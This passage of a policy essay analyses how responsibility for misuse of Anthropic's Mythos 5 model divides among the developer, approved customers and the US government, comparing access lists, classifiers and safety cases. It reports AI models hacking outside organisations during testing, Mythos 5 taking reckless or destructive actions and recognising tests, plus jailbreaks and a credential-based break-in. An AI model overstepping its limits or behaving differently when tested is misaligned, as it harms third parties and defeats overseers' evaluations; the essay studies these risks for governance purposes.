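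ARI would let senior officials stop a release or recall a model in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on a Friday evening, so under ARI's rule officials would have had to go to court by Monday evening with substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. They never had to show a judge such evidence, and the controls lasted until June 30. ARI's plan therefore limits the government's power over a developer more tightly than export law did, but it still gives the developer no legal credit for the government's approval.

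### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times.

The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They promised four layers of control:

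1. Internal controls, which monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
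4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies made these commitments "regardless of whether this is required". That phrase is the accord's clearest support for the view that a developer's duty does not depend on what the government demands. Trump also signed the accord, so an official would have some trouble reconciling it with a claim that a government list had relieved Anthropic of its duties.

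However, the accord is voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it only "morally binding". It names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could presumably hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

The signatories may not have agreed about what they were signing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as though this settled the matter, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the first two layers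 depend on managers acting on the warnings they receive. The outside auditor and the board committee might help, but only if someone tells them about those warnings.

The four layers also deal mainly with a model that misbehaves. The accord followed several cases in which models broke into outside systems during tests, and its controls are meant to ensure that a company's technology "behaves as intended". If an approved customer asks Mythos 5 to attack a hospital and it complies, the model may be behaving as intended. The promise to monitor cybersecurity risks after release probably covers such misuse, but the companies did not say so.

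### Threats that officials keep secret

The main objection to this view is that a developer cannot be held responsible for threats that officials do not tell it about. OpenAI's blueprint notes that the government holds classified intelligence that no private company can replicate. Suppose officials know that a foreign spy service has recruited an engineer at an approved bank, but cannot tell Anthropic without exposing a source. If the engineer uses Mythos 5 to break into a hospital, it seems unfair to blame Anthropic for a danger that the government kept secret.

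The government has also kept its method of judging models private. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this had annoyed smaller labs. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework behind the June 2 executive order. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued that Trump had set up "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. The large labs that met officials at the White House in August presumably know more about the framework than the public does, but they may not know what officials know about a particular customer.

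Defenders of this view reply that a developer only has to do what a reasonable developer would do with the information it has. In the example of the bank, Anthropic would not be at fault for failing to discover the spy. It might well be at fault if the engineer spent a week asking Mythos 5 to probe hospital networks that had nothing to do with the bank, and nobody at Anthropic looked because the bank was on the government's list.

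Secrecy also makes the government's permission a weaker reason for Anthropic to relax its precautions. If Anthropic does not know whether officials checked how the bank protects its passwords, it cannot assume that they did. An offshore operator, by contrast, knows what the regulator accepted because it wrote the safety case. In June, Anthropic could have asked officials what they had checked. If they refused to answer, it could still have watched the accounts more closely or left more safeguards on.

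This reply is convincing for safeguards that depend on information the developer already has, and those safeguards cover a lot of misuse. But under it, officials are still partly responsible if they knew about the engineer and did nothing. The developer can keep its whole duty while others have duties too. This is closer to the nuclear rule than the idea that the developer alone is responsible for everything, because the IAEA gives the operator the "prime" responsibility and gives governments and contractors responsibilities of their own.

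The IAEA also allows an exception in a footnote, which says that in some circumstances the government may assume responsibility for a facility's safety. For AI, the clearest case would be an order to supply a model without a safeguard that the developer wanted to keep, or to go on serving a customer that the developer wanted to cut off. A developer that objected and then obeyed would have a much better excuse than one that had only received permission. Nothing on the public record suggests that Lutnick's June 26 decision was such an order. It gave permission for a model that Anthropic itself had chosen to give fewer safeguards.

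What a "reasonable developer" would do is harder to determine when there are only about five frontier labs, by Khan's count. Courts often look at what is normal in an industry, which here could mean whatever a few competitors do. If they all began to treat a government list as a substitute for monitoring, a company that did the same might look reasonable. ARI's plan is meant to avoid this by having the regulator judge what is adequate without defaulting to industry practice. Until Congress passes something like it, judges would have to decide case by case, and they differ in how much weight they give to a company's compliance with government rules.

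## The view that responsibility follows control

Nuclear and offshore rules give the operator the prime responsibility for safety and leave smaller duties to everyone else. On a third view, no one has prime responsibility, and each party is responsible for what it controlled. Anthropic would answer for the model, its classifiers and its monitoring. An approved organisation would answer for its staff, their logins and what they did with the model. The government would answer for its list and for the effects of its orders.

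Lutnick's June 26 letter already split the work roughly this way. The Commerce Department evaluated the "diversion risks" and chose the organisations for the list, according to Axios, and Anthropic then began restoring their access. The exemption covered whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so each one presumably chose which of its staff would use the model.

### Why each party should answer for its own part

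Blaming a company for something it cannot prevent does not make anyone more careful. If Anthropic had to pay whenever a customer's employee typed a password into a fake login page, the customer would have less reason to train its staff, and Anthropic could not train them itself. Officials would have less reason to choose organisations carefully if developers were held responsible for every organisation on a government list.

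In the example of the spy at an approved bank, officials and Anthropic would each answer for the warning signs they had ignored. The view also holds the government responsible for harm that its own orders cause. Security teams lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks in June. If attackers had broken into one of their companies in that time through a flaw that Mythos 5 would have caught, the government would answer for the loss, because neither the company nor Anthropic had a choice about the suspension. This would be hard to prove, because the company would have to show that it would have found and fixed the flaw in time with the model.

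*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that responsibility "migrates from governments toward firms" as regulators increasingly ask who may use a model and for what purpose. The provider then has to watch the users, judge their intentions and step in, though its commercial interests do not always match the public's. Reddie, who directs a risk and security lab at Berkeley, wrote this the day after Lutnick's letter. Anthropic still had to watch its customers after the government had taken over choosing them.

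Reddie lists how careful the companies have to be as an open question. Reddie also notes that many developers want compliance obligations to fall mainly on users rather than providers. Dividing responsibility by control would suit those developers, which is a reason to look closely at where they draw the lines.

### Who has the final say inside a company

Much of the damage an AI agent can do depends on facts that only its deployer, the organisation using it, knows. If an agent changes a setting in a company's live payment system, the model's provider sees only a command, but the company knows whether the change is routine or could stop customers from paying. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, uses cases like this to argue that much of the final say over what a model does should go to the deployer rather than the provider.

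Wang ultimately divides control between the provider and the deployer. The provider decides whether to release a dangerous capability, because it sees the danger earliest. The deployer decides, under its own rules, whether a particular action goes ahead. If an action raises both kinds of concern, both controls apply.

Wang proposes making the deployer's decisions visible by attaching a record to each action instead of relying on the provider's log of the session. The record would follow the action through five checkpoints, including a check that the action is allowed, an approval and an account of the outcome. After an accident, investigators could see who had approved what, even at a company that used several providers' models.

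Wang reads official guidance in the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada as mostly supporting this view. Singapore's guidance is especially clear that organisations deploying AI agents remain accountable for them. The EU places more responsibility on providers, although its AI Act also gives deployers duties. Wang also cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control.

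Wang does not claim that every company should decide for itself whether to have a dangerous capability, or that the records would prevent catastrophes. Wang also admits that being close to the recording system the paper recommends creates a risk of bias.

Wang wants the deployer to decide because the deployer suffers the legal and commercial consequences of a bad decision. A company that breaks its own payment system does suffer them. But if a thief uses a power company's Mythos 5 login to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the harm. Wang's argument is a good reason to let the power company run its own network, but a much weaker one for letting it decide how carefully to guard a hacking tool.

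### What the customer needs from the developer

A customer cannot reasonably take on its share of responsibility without knowing what the model might do and which precautions the developer is counting on. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) simulated a customer trying to work this out. Over twelve weeks, a team of four played the staff of RobotCorp, an invented company that wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots, which work beside people.

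Google DeepMind had already published a safety case arguing that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of its own. The team building RobotCorp's safety case tried to use this as one component, but it was unsuitable. Google DeepMind had made the claim for use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, and Barrett and colleagues point out that a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". Barrett and colleagues also took "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's case to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Finally, reviewers had raised objections to the case that remained unresolved. The team changed the decision from whether to approve the coding agent to whether RobotCorp should invest in more controls and evidence.

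Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply a safety justification with the model, as suppliers of railway and industrial safety equipment do with their products. It would state the conditions under which the developer's claims hold and what the customer must do to meet them. It would also describe the known ways the model can fail or be attacked, and give test results for an exact version, so that the customer could tell when an update made the results out of date. For Mythos 5, Anthropic might say that its risk estimate assumes every user needs a second proof of identity as well as a password, so the power company would know that it had to require both.

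The trial was small, and Barrett and colleagues do not present RobotCorp's safety case as finished. They lacked evidence that the new controls would work, and they did not try their proposed tests of whether a manager understands the case. Their proposal is also mainly about an AI that misbehaves, so applying it to thieves stretches it somewhat. But when they compared RobotCorp's case with British guidance on insider threats, they noticed that the case left out the possibility of the AI helping a malicious person get into systems or data. A power company writing its own case could easily miss the same thing.

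### Matching access to capability

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access, run by regulating bodies such as national AI safety institutes instead of developers. Anyone could use deliberately limited models for learning. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, with tighter checks as capability rose. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, and only through a service that identifies users, records what they do and can cut them off.

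A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use it (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The system's tier is the highest of the four scores:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A developer therefore could not get a powerful hacking model into a lower tier by calling it educational. Mythos 5 would clearly belong in the top tier.

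Toh and Jain also define the limit on the access a regulator may allow as the widest access at which expected harm stays below the regulator's tolerance. Expected harm depends partly on controls such as logging and revocation, and the developer of a hosted model runs many of those controls. A regulator could not properly decide who gets access without knowing how well the developer watches its users, so the government's job and the developer's are hard to separate. Blame would also be hard to divide if the estimate of harm turned out to be wrong.

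Toh and Jain say that tiers would not eliminate misuse. Their graphs are illustrative and not based on measurements, and the scheme needs regulators who can run it and better methods for testing models. They want every use of a frontier model to be traceable to an accountable party but do not work out how that party would share the blame with the developer and the regulator.

### A stolen login at a power company

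A week before Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic invited 150 more organisations to use the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic did not name them, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that they included power companies. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

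Suppose a power company is on Lutnick's list. A thief steals an engineer's login and uses Mythos 5 from another country to attack a hospital.

| What | Who controls it | What could they have done? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anthropic | Nothing useful, since the thief uses Anthropic's service and never needs a copy of the model |
| Classifiers | Anthropic | Blocked requests to attack the hospital, though not the theft itself |
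| User accounts | The power company gives them to staff, and Anthropic can suspend them | The company could have demanded a second proof of identity and closed unused accounts. Anthropic could have made this a condition of access |
| Network permissions | The power company | Accepted logins only from its own network, if the service allowed it. Limits on what the model can reach inside the company would not protect the hospital |
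| Logs | Anthropic, or a cloud provider if the company uses the model through one | Noticed that the engineer's account was suddenly behaving differently |
| List of users | The Commerce Department chooses organisations, and the power company chooses people | The department could have checked how the company protects its logins |

The power company had the best chance of preventing the theft. Once the thief was in, Anthropic probably had the best chance of preventing the attack. Anthropic had lifted the cybersecurity safeguards itself, as it explained at launch. So the power company would be responsible mainly for losing the login, and both companies might be responsible for the damage to the hospital. Officials would have a smaller share of the responsibility, unless they had reason to know that the power company was careless. Some of the approved institutions were government agencies, according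 to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). If one of them lost a login, the government would be responsible for the account as well as for the list of approved institutions.

Something like this theft had already happened. In April, members of a private online forum gained access to the earlier Mythos model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, added that they had guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices and still had access when the story came out. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking, and Anthropic said there was no sign that its own systems had been affected.

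The contractor had some control over the login, but it would not appear in the table because it was neither a customer nor on a government list of users. Anthropic had chosen the contractor, kept the model at a location outsiders could guess, and evidently had not shut the group out by the time Bloomberg reported on it. Judging responsibility only by whose login it was would understate Anthropic's share.

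### When Anthropic hands over the logs

The division in the table can also change. Anthropic keeps records for 30 days to catch attacks that only show up across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. By default its staff cannot read the records, but a small group of reviewers can when, for example, an automated system flags something. If a customer uses the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform, the retained data stays on that platform.

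Many banks and other regulated companies found this difficult. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems still look for serious misuse, including signs of stolen credentials, but they send warnings to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. One customer described this as keeping "custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection". According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic plans to phase this in from autumn 2026, and customers can already use Fable 5 and its successors.

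If Mythos 5 customers could have the same arrangement, the power company would have to deal with warnings about its engineer's account. This makes some sense, since its security staff can phone the engineer and ask. But if a warning arrived on a Saturday night and nobody read it until Monday, the thief could use the account all weekend even though everyone had done their part. Anthropic's system would have sent the warning, the company would never have promised to have someone on duty at weekends, and the government would never have asked about it.

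Attackers could also split the work between logins stolen from several approved organisations, so that no customer saw more than part of it. Anthropic wants to catch misuse spread across many sessions and accounts, but it has not said whether it would connect warnings from different customers.

The view might let a developer reduce its responsibility by giving up control. Supporters can reply that giving up control is a decision, and that Anthropic would be responsible for making it carelessly. This seems right, but it makes Anthropic responsible for how well its customers do the jobs it has handed them.

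### Writing the duties down

Supporters also reply that contracts and licences can close the gaps. Anthropic's contract with the power company could require a second proof of identity, specify who must read warnings at weekends, and let Anthropic suspend an account if nobody responds within an hour. The conditions of use that Barrett and colleagues want from developers would be a good basis for such a contract. The government could make similar conditions part of its permission and remove from the list any organisation that broke them.

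This would deal with the warning that nobody read. It would help less with problems nobody had thought of, such as a contractor's login giving an online forum access to the model. The government's own duties would also be hard to pin down. Techzine's *U.S. determines who gets access to the most powerful AI models* reported complaints from legal experts and advocacy groups that the criteria for choosing organisations were unclear. It is hard to show that officials checked an organisation badly if they have not said what they check.

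The hospital, meanwhile, has not signed anything. The federal government is hard to sue, even if officials were partly to blame. If Anthropic and the power company each paid only for their own share of the damage, the hospital would be left to cover the government's share.

Someone also has to make sure that these duties fit together. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since it deals directly with the government, the customer and any cloud provider in between. But if Anthropic has to check that the others have done their parts, its responsibility is very close to the prime responsibility of an offshore operator.

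## Whether limiting who has access can replace safeguards

If a thief uses a power company's Mythos 5 login to attack a hospital, the list of approved organisations has failed, and the only limits on what the model will do are the safeguards that Anthropic left on. Anthropic had lifted the cybersecurity classifiers because it trusted the approved organisations. Whether that was reasonable depends on how much danger the list removes compared with the classifiers it replaced. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms address such questions by writing a safety case, and the method also works, up to a point, for the misuse of an AI model.

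### How a safety case is built

A safety case begins with one claim about the whole system, such as that a platform is safe enough to operate. The writer divides it into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test result or a calculation, can support each one. Nobody can test everything, so the writer states the rest as assumptions. If an assumption is false, or the operator changes how it uses the system, the case no longer holds, and the operator has to repair the case or stop using the system.

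*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm and argues that the developer's own measures will prevent it.

Anthropic could not make a convincing case that Mythos 5 was incapable of dangerous hacking. In one test, it asked the model to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two June models.

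Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out a control case for an invented developer. Its AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and the developer has to show that the assistant does not raise the risk above a threshold, T, such as a number of expected deaths a year. It supports this with three claims:

1. The assistant could push the risk above T only by helping novices along one particular route. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
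2. The risk stays below T as long as the developer keeps the safeguards on and follows its own procedures.
3. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

Most of the evidence is about how hard it is to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer pays a red team, people who attack the system to test it, to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how long each person takes. A separate red team tests how hard it is to open a new account after a ban.

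The developer then estimates the yearly risk, R:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage a successful attempt does. The chance of success after someone has spent time t on an attempt is p(t), and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift. The safeguards lower the risk by making each attempt slower:

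p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

A person who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests, plus E(r) days to get them past the safeguards. At two requests a day, 100 requests take 50 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 150 days, the person needs 200 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would presumably give up before then.

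The developer keeps looking for jailbreaks after release. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month limit is arbitrary, but in one of their simulations the risk took three months to exceed T after a universal jailbreak appeared.

This case would no longer hold if, for example, attackers were more skilled than the red team or someone removed the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues also say that such a case is hard to justify when a person can do great harm quickly or with a few requests. This is a serious limitation for hacking, because an attacker already inside a hospital's network may need days rather than months to do serious harm.

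*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and a company that has not set a limit cannot claim that its risk is within that limit. The scores measure only written commitments, so a company could be doing more than its score suggests.

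In 2025, Google DeepMind published the safety case on scheming that the RobotCorp team tried to reuse. But Barrett and colleagues warn that when developers rush, or let an AI draft the documents, a safety case may exist without anyone properly understanding the system.

The evidence has also become harder to collect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. Clymer and colleagues had assumed that models could not reliably fake good behaviour during safety testing. Anthropic reported significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, though it thought this probably had not undermined its overall findings about the model's behaviour.

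### Classifiers for the public, a list for Mythos 5

Fable 5's protections are much like those in the hypothetical case. A program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a classifier. The two results together determine whether it is blocked. If it is, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead in most Anthropic products.

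Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. For example, a programmer who asks why an application crashes when someone enters a very long password is probably fixing a bug, but the classifier might block the question because attackers look for such crashes too. The margin helps because an attacker who disguises a request just well enough to get past the classifier will usually get only answers that are not very dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, it said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

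Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into minor, narrow and universal ones by how far past the classifier they reach. Minor jailbreaks reach only the margin, or sometimes requests that could be either defensive or hostile. Anthropic rated the Amazon researchers' technique, and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30, as minor.

The tests before launch went fairly well:

- In a public contest, people made about 100,000 attempts to get past similar classifiers on Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one.
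- An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards.
- The UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within hours. After about two more days it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

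The contestants could not automate their attacks, and most never used Fable 5 itself. In another test, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. They did so only after 27 turns on average, so an attacker might make some useful progress before being blocked. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That is probably enough to discourage most novices, but a foreign intelligence service could easily keep attacking for several weeks.

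Mythos 5 had no such classifiers for cybersecurity, although Anthropic still kept records of what its users did. The company planned a similar arrangement for some biologists, whose version would have the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cybersecurity classifiers on. This is a sensible way to use an access list, because someone who stole a biologist's login would still find it hard to use the model for hacking.

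Anthropic does not describe access limits as complete protection. For chemical and biological weapons, the system card lists controls over who gets an exemption alongside classifiers, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and security against theft of the weights. Protection against hacking depends much more on limiting who can use Mythos 5, yet the system card's robustness section covers only attacks on classifiers. It reports no test of attempts to obtain a Mythos 5 login, for example by sending a fake login page to an approved company's staff. Clymer and colleagues' test of how easily a banned user can return would be a good model for such a test.

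Classifiers cannot replace an access list either, at least for people who need the dangerous ability. Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model, and so was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic has kept releasing its best models in two forms, and did so again in September, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

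### Scoring a jailbreak and a stolen login

In June neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is how many different kinds of attack it works for.
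- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone can find or obtain the technique.

The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain, since Anthropic found that much weaker models could do the same things. It would score fairly low on ease of weaponisation, because the researchers needed several manual steps to get their scripts. Its score for breadth is less clear, but it would score high on discoverability once newspapers had printed the words "fix this code". Anthropic's June 30 proposal does not settle how to combine the four scores, so two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

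Anthropic's criteria for jailbreaks can also be applied to a stolen Mythos 5 login. The thief gets abilities that no public model offers, across many kinds of hacking, without having to trick a classifier. Only discoverability would be low, because the thief first has to steal the login. For the thief, the login is about as useful as a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The main difference is that a universal jailbreak can spread to thousands of people in a day, while Anthropic can close a stolen account as soon as it notices the theft.

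### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Anthropic gives a model without safeguards to 100 organisations with 50 users each, and one account in every 1,000 is hostile because somebody has stolen it or its owner means harm. Anthropic also offers a version with safeguards to 100 million members of the public, of whom one in 100,000 is hostile. The rate is higher among the organisations because the model without safeguards is much more worth stealing.

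| Release | Accounts | Hostile accounts | Hostile accounts that get past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, with a safeguard that stops 95% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.25 |
| List, with no safeguard | 5,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Public, with a safeguard that stops 99% | 100 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| Public, with no safeguard | 100 million | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With these numbers, the list alone does slightly better than the public safeguard alone, letting through 5 accounts instead of 10. Adding a safeguard to the list cuts the number to 0.25, even though this safeguard is worse than the public one.

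The safeguard for approved organisations could not be Fable 5's classifier, because it would also block the defensive work they want the model for. Monitoring that detects, for example, a power company's engineer starting to probe a hospital's network would be a better choice.

The comparison changes if hostile users with the unrestricted model do more harm than those who get past the public safeguards, because most jailbreaks are narrow. If each user in the first group does 1 unit of harm and each in the second does 0.1, the public release causes 1 unit in total and the restricted release without safeguards causes 5, so restricting access alone is now the worse choice. Adding the 95% safeguard to the restricted release reduces its harm to 0.25 units.

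The list alone is worse whenever a hostile account on it does more than twice as much damage as a public account that gets through. If the list also had the 95% safeguard, the hostile account would have to do more than 40 times as much. Twice as much seems quite likely, because Mythos 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at building attacks and a person who steals such a login may be very skilled.

The table also does not show the effect of shared causes of failure, where one fault defeats a protection for many accounts at once. If each of the five hostile accounts independently has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguard, there is about a 23% chance that at least one succeeds and almost no chance that all five do. If a single fault instead turns the safeguard off for everyone 5% of the time, the average number of accounts that get through is still 0.25, but there is a 5% chance that all five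 do.

Shared causes of failure can also raise the average number of hostile users who get through. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a universal jailbreak spreads among the public and lets in all 1,000 hostile users. The expected number then rises from 10 to 109. With an access list, a burglar who breaks into one organisation might steal all 50 of its logins, which would make about 55 hostile accounts, of which about 3 would get past the safeguard. If the break-in also disabled the monitoring, all 55 would get through. A list and a safeguard multiply each other's effect only when they fail for different reasons.

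### Dangers that a list of users does not reduce

Vetting an organisation gives some information about its owners and purposes but much less about whether its passwords will be leaked or stolen, and a trustworthy organisation can still employ someone who would misuse the model.

A list of approved users does not help if someone steals the weights. The thief could run the model on other computers, without Anthropic's accounts, classifiers or records. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, a thief would get the abilities of Mythos 5 even if Anthropic had sold only Fable 5. In the system card, Anthropic says that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think that states were prioritizing such attempts.

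The model can also do harm that no user intended, as when Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during testing, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that policymakers should therefore treat Mythos as a loss-of-control problem as well as a tool that criminals might misuse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to do what a user had asked. If an approved engineer asks it to fix a server and it deletes somebody's data in the process, vetting the engineer more thoroughly would not have prevented the loss.

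### People who got in anyway

The best-known break-in to a restricted model involved Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Members of an online forum found it by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

Fortune reported that the information behind the guess came from a breach at Mercor, a company that supplies people to train AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the attackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, a software supplier that had allegedly relied on fake security credentials from another company. Anyone vetting the Glasswing partners probably would not have looked at this chain of suppliers, since none of the weak points was at a partner.

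Since the group reportedly did no hacking with the model, this was a failure of the access limits without any known harm.

Anthropic's August risk report, summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), gives the company's own account of a break-in. In April an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had used a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological weapons requests. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. This may be the same episode as the forum's, since the month and the model match, but the two descriptions differ too much to be sure.

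The same report described a larger failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. For those eleven months, Anthropic in effect relied on limiting access instead of on the classifiers. It had left vetting those people to its suppliers, many of which could not have screened out even fairly unskilled attackers.

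The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious requests, so the people who would normally have noticed a problem had no records to check. This is the kind of shared cause of failure that the invented numbers illustrate.

Anthropic later had another of its models search the old conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

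If one in every 1,000 contractors had been hostile, as in the invented example, about 50 hostile people would have had unfiltered access. The real number seems to have been much lower, although the search may have missed some, and contractors who did not know that the filters were off had little reason to try misusing the model.

The record of misuse since then is also fairly reassuring. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. But the report can include only misuse that Anthropic noticed, and a careful thief using an approved company's account would be hard to notice because their activity would look much like a legitimate customer's.

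### An aircraft that everyone thought was safe

In September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. The defence ministry and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod about a year earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, which was leaking fuel reaching a very hot pipe. Those who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over thirty years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to support a conclusion they already held, so they did not look hard for reasons it might be wrong.

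A government list could easily encourage the same habit. If officials have already approved 100 organisations, a developer writing a safety case for Mythos 5 may assume those users are safe and then look for evidence to support that. Decades of flying gave some support to the assumption that the Nimrod was safe, but Mythos 5 had been out for only three days when the government ordered Anthropic to withhold it.

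Anthropic had already made a similar oversight in its first risk report, in February 2026, which left out the contractors' platforms and rated the risk from its models as very low. In August it corrected that rating to low and wrote that finding the gap had made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". This is much better than the Nimrod case, where it took a crash to expose the gap. But the classifiers had been off for months when Anthropic published the February report, so writing a risk assessment did not keep it from missing a basic fault.

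### A list that the government can change

The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper has to show that its safeguards will stay in place, partly with evidence that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove them. Anthropic could not say this about Commerce Secretary Lutnick's list, because he had kept the right to change it at any time. An official could add fifty organisations in an afternoon, for reasons unrelated to how well they protected their logins.

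In the invented example, giving 100 organisations access without a safeguard lets 5 hostile accounts through. At 200 organisations the number is 10, the same as for the safeguarded public release, and at 1,000 it is 50. A safety case based on the 100-organisation list would no longer be valid, even though the model had not changed. Real lists grow, as the one for the earlier Mythos model did. Security teams can now apply for access to the latest version through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

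Removing organisations from the access list can also weaken the case for supplying a model. One argument for supplying Mythos 5 is that defenders will use it to find flaws before attackers do. If officials removed most defenders from the list, the remaining accounts might pose little risk, but there would be less reason to accept it.

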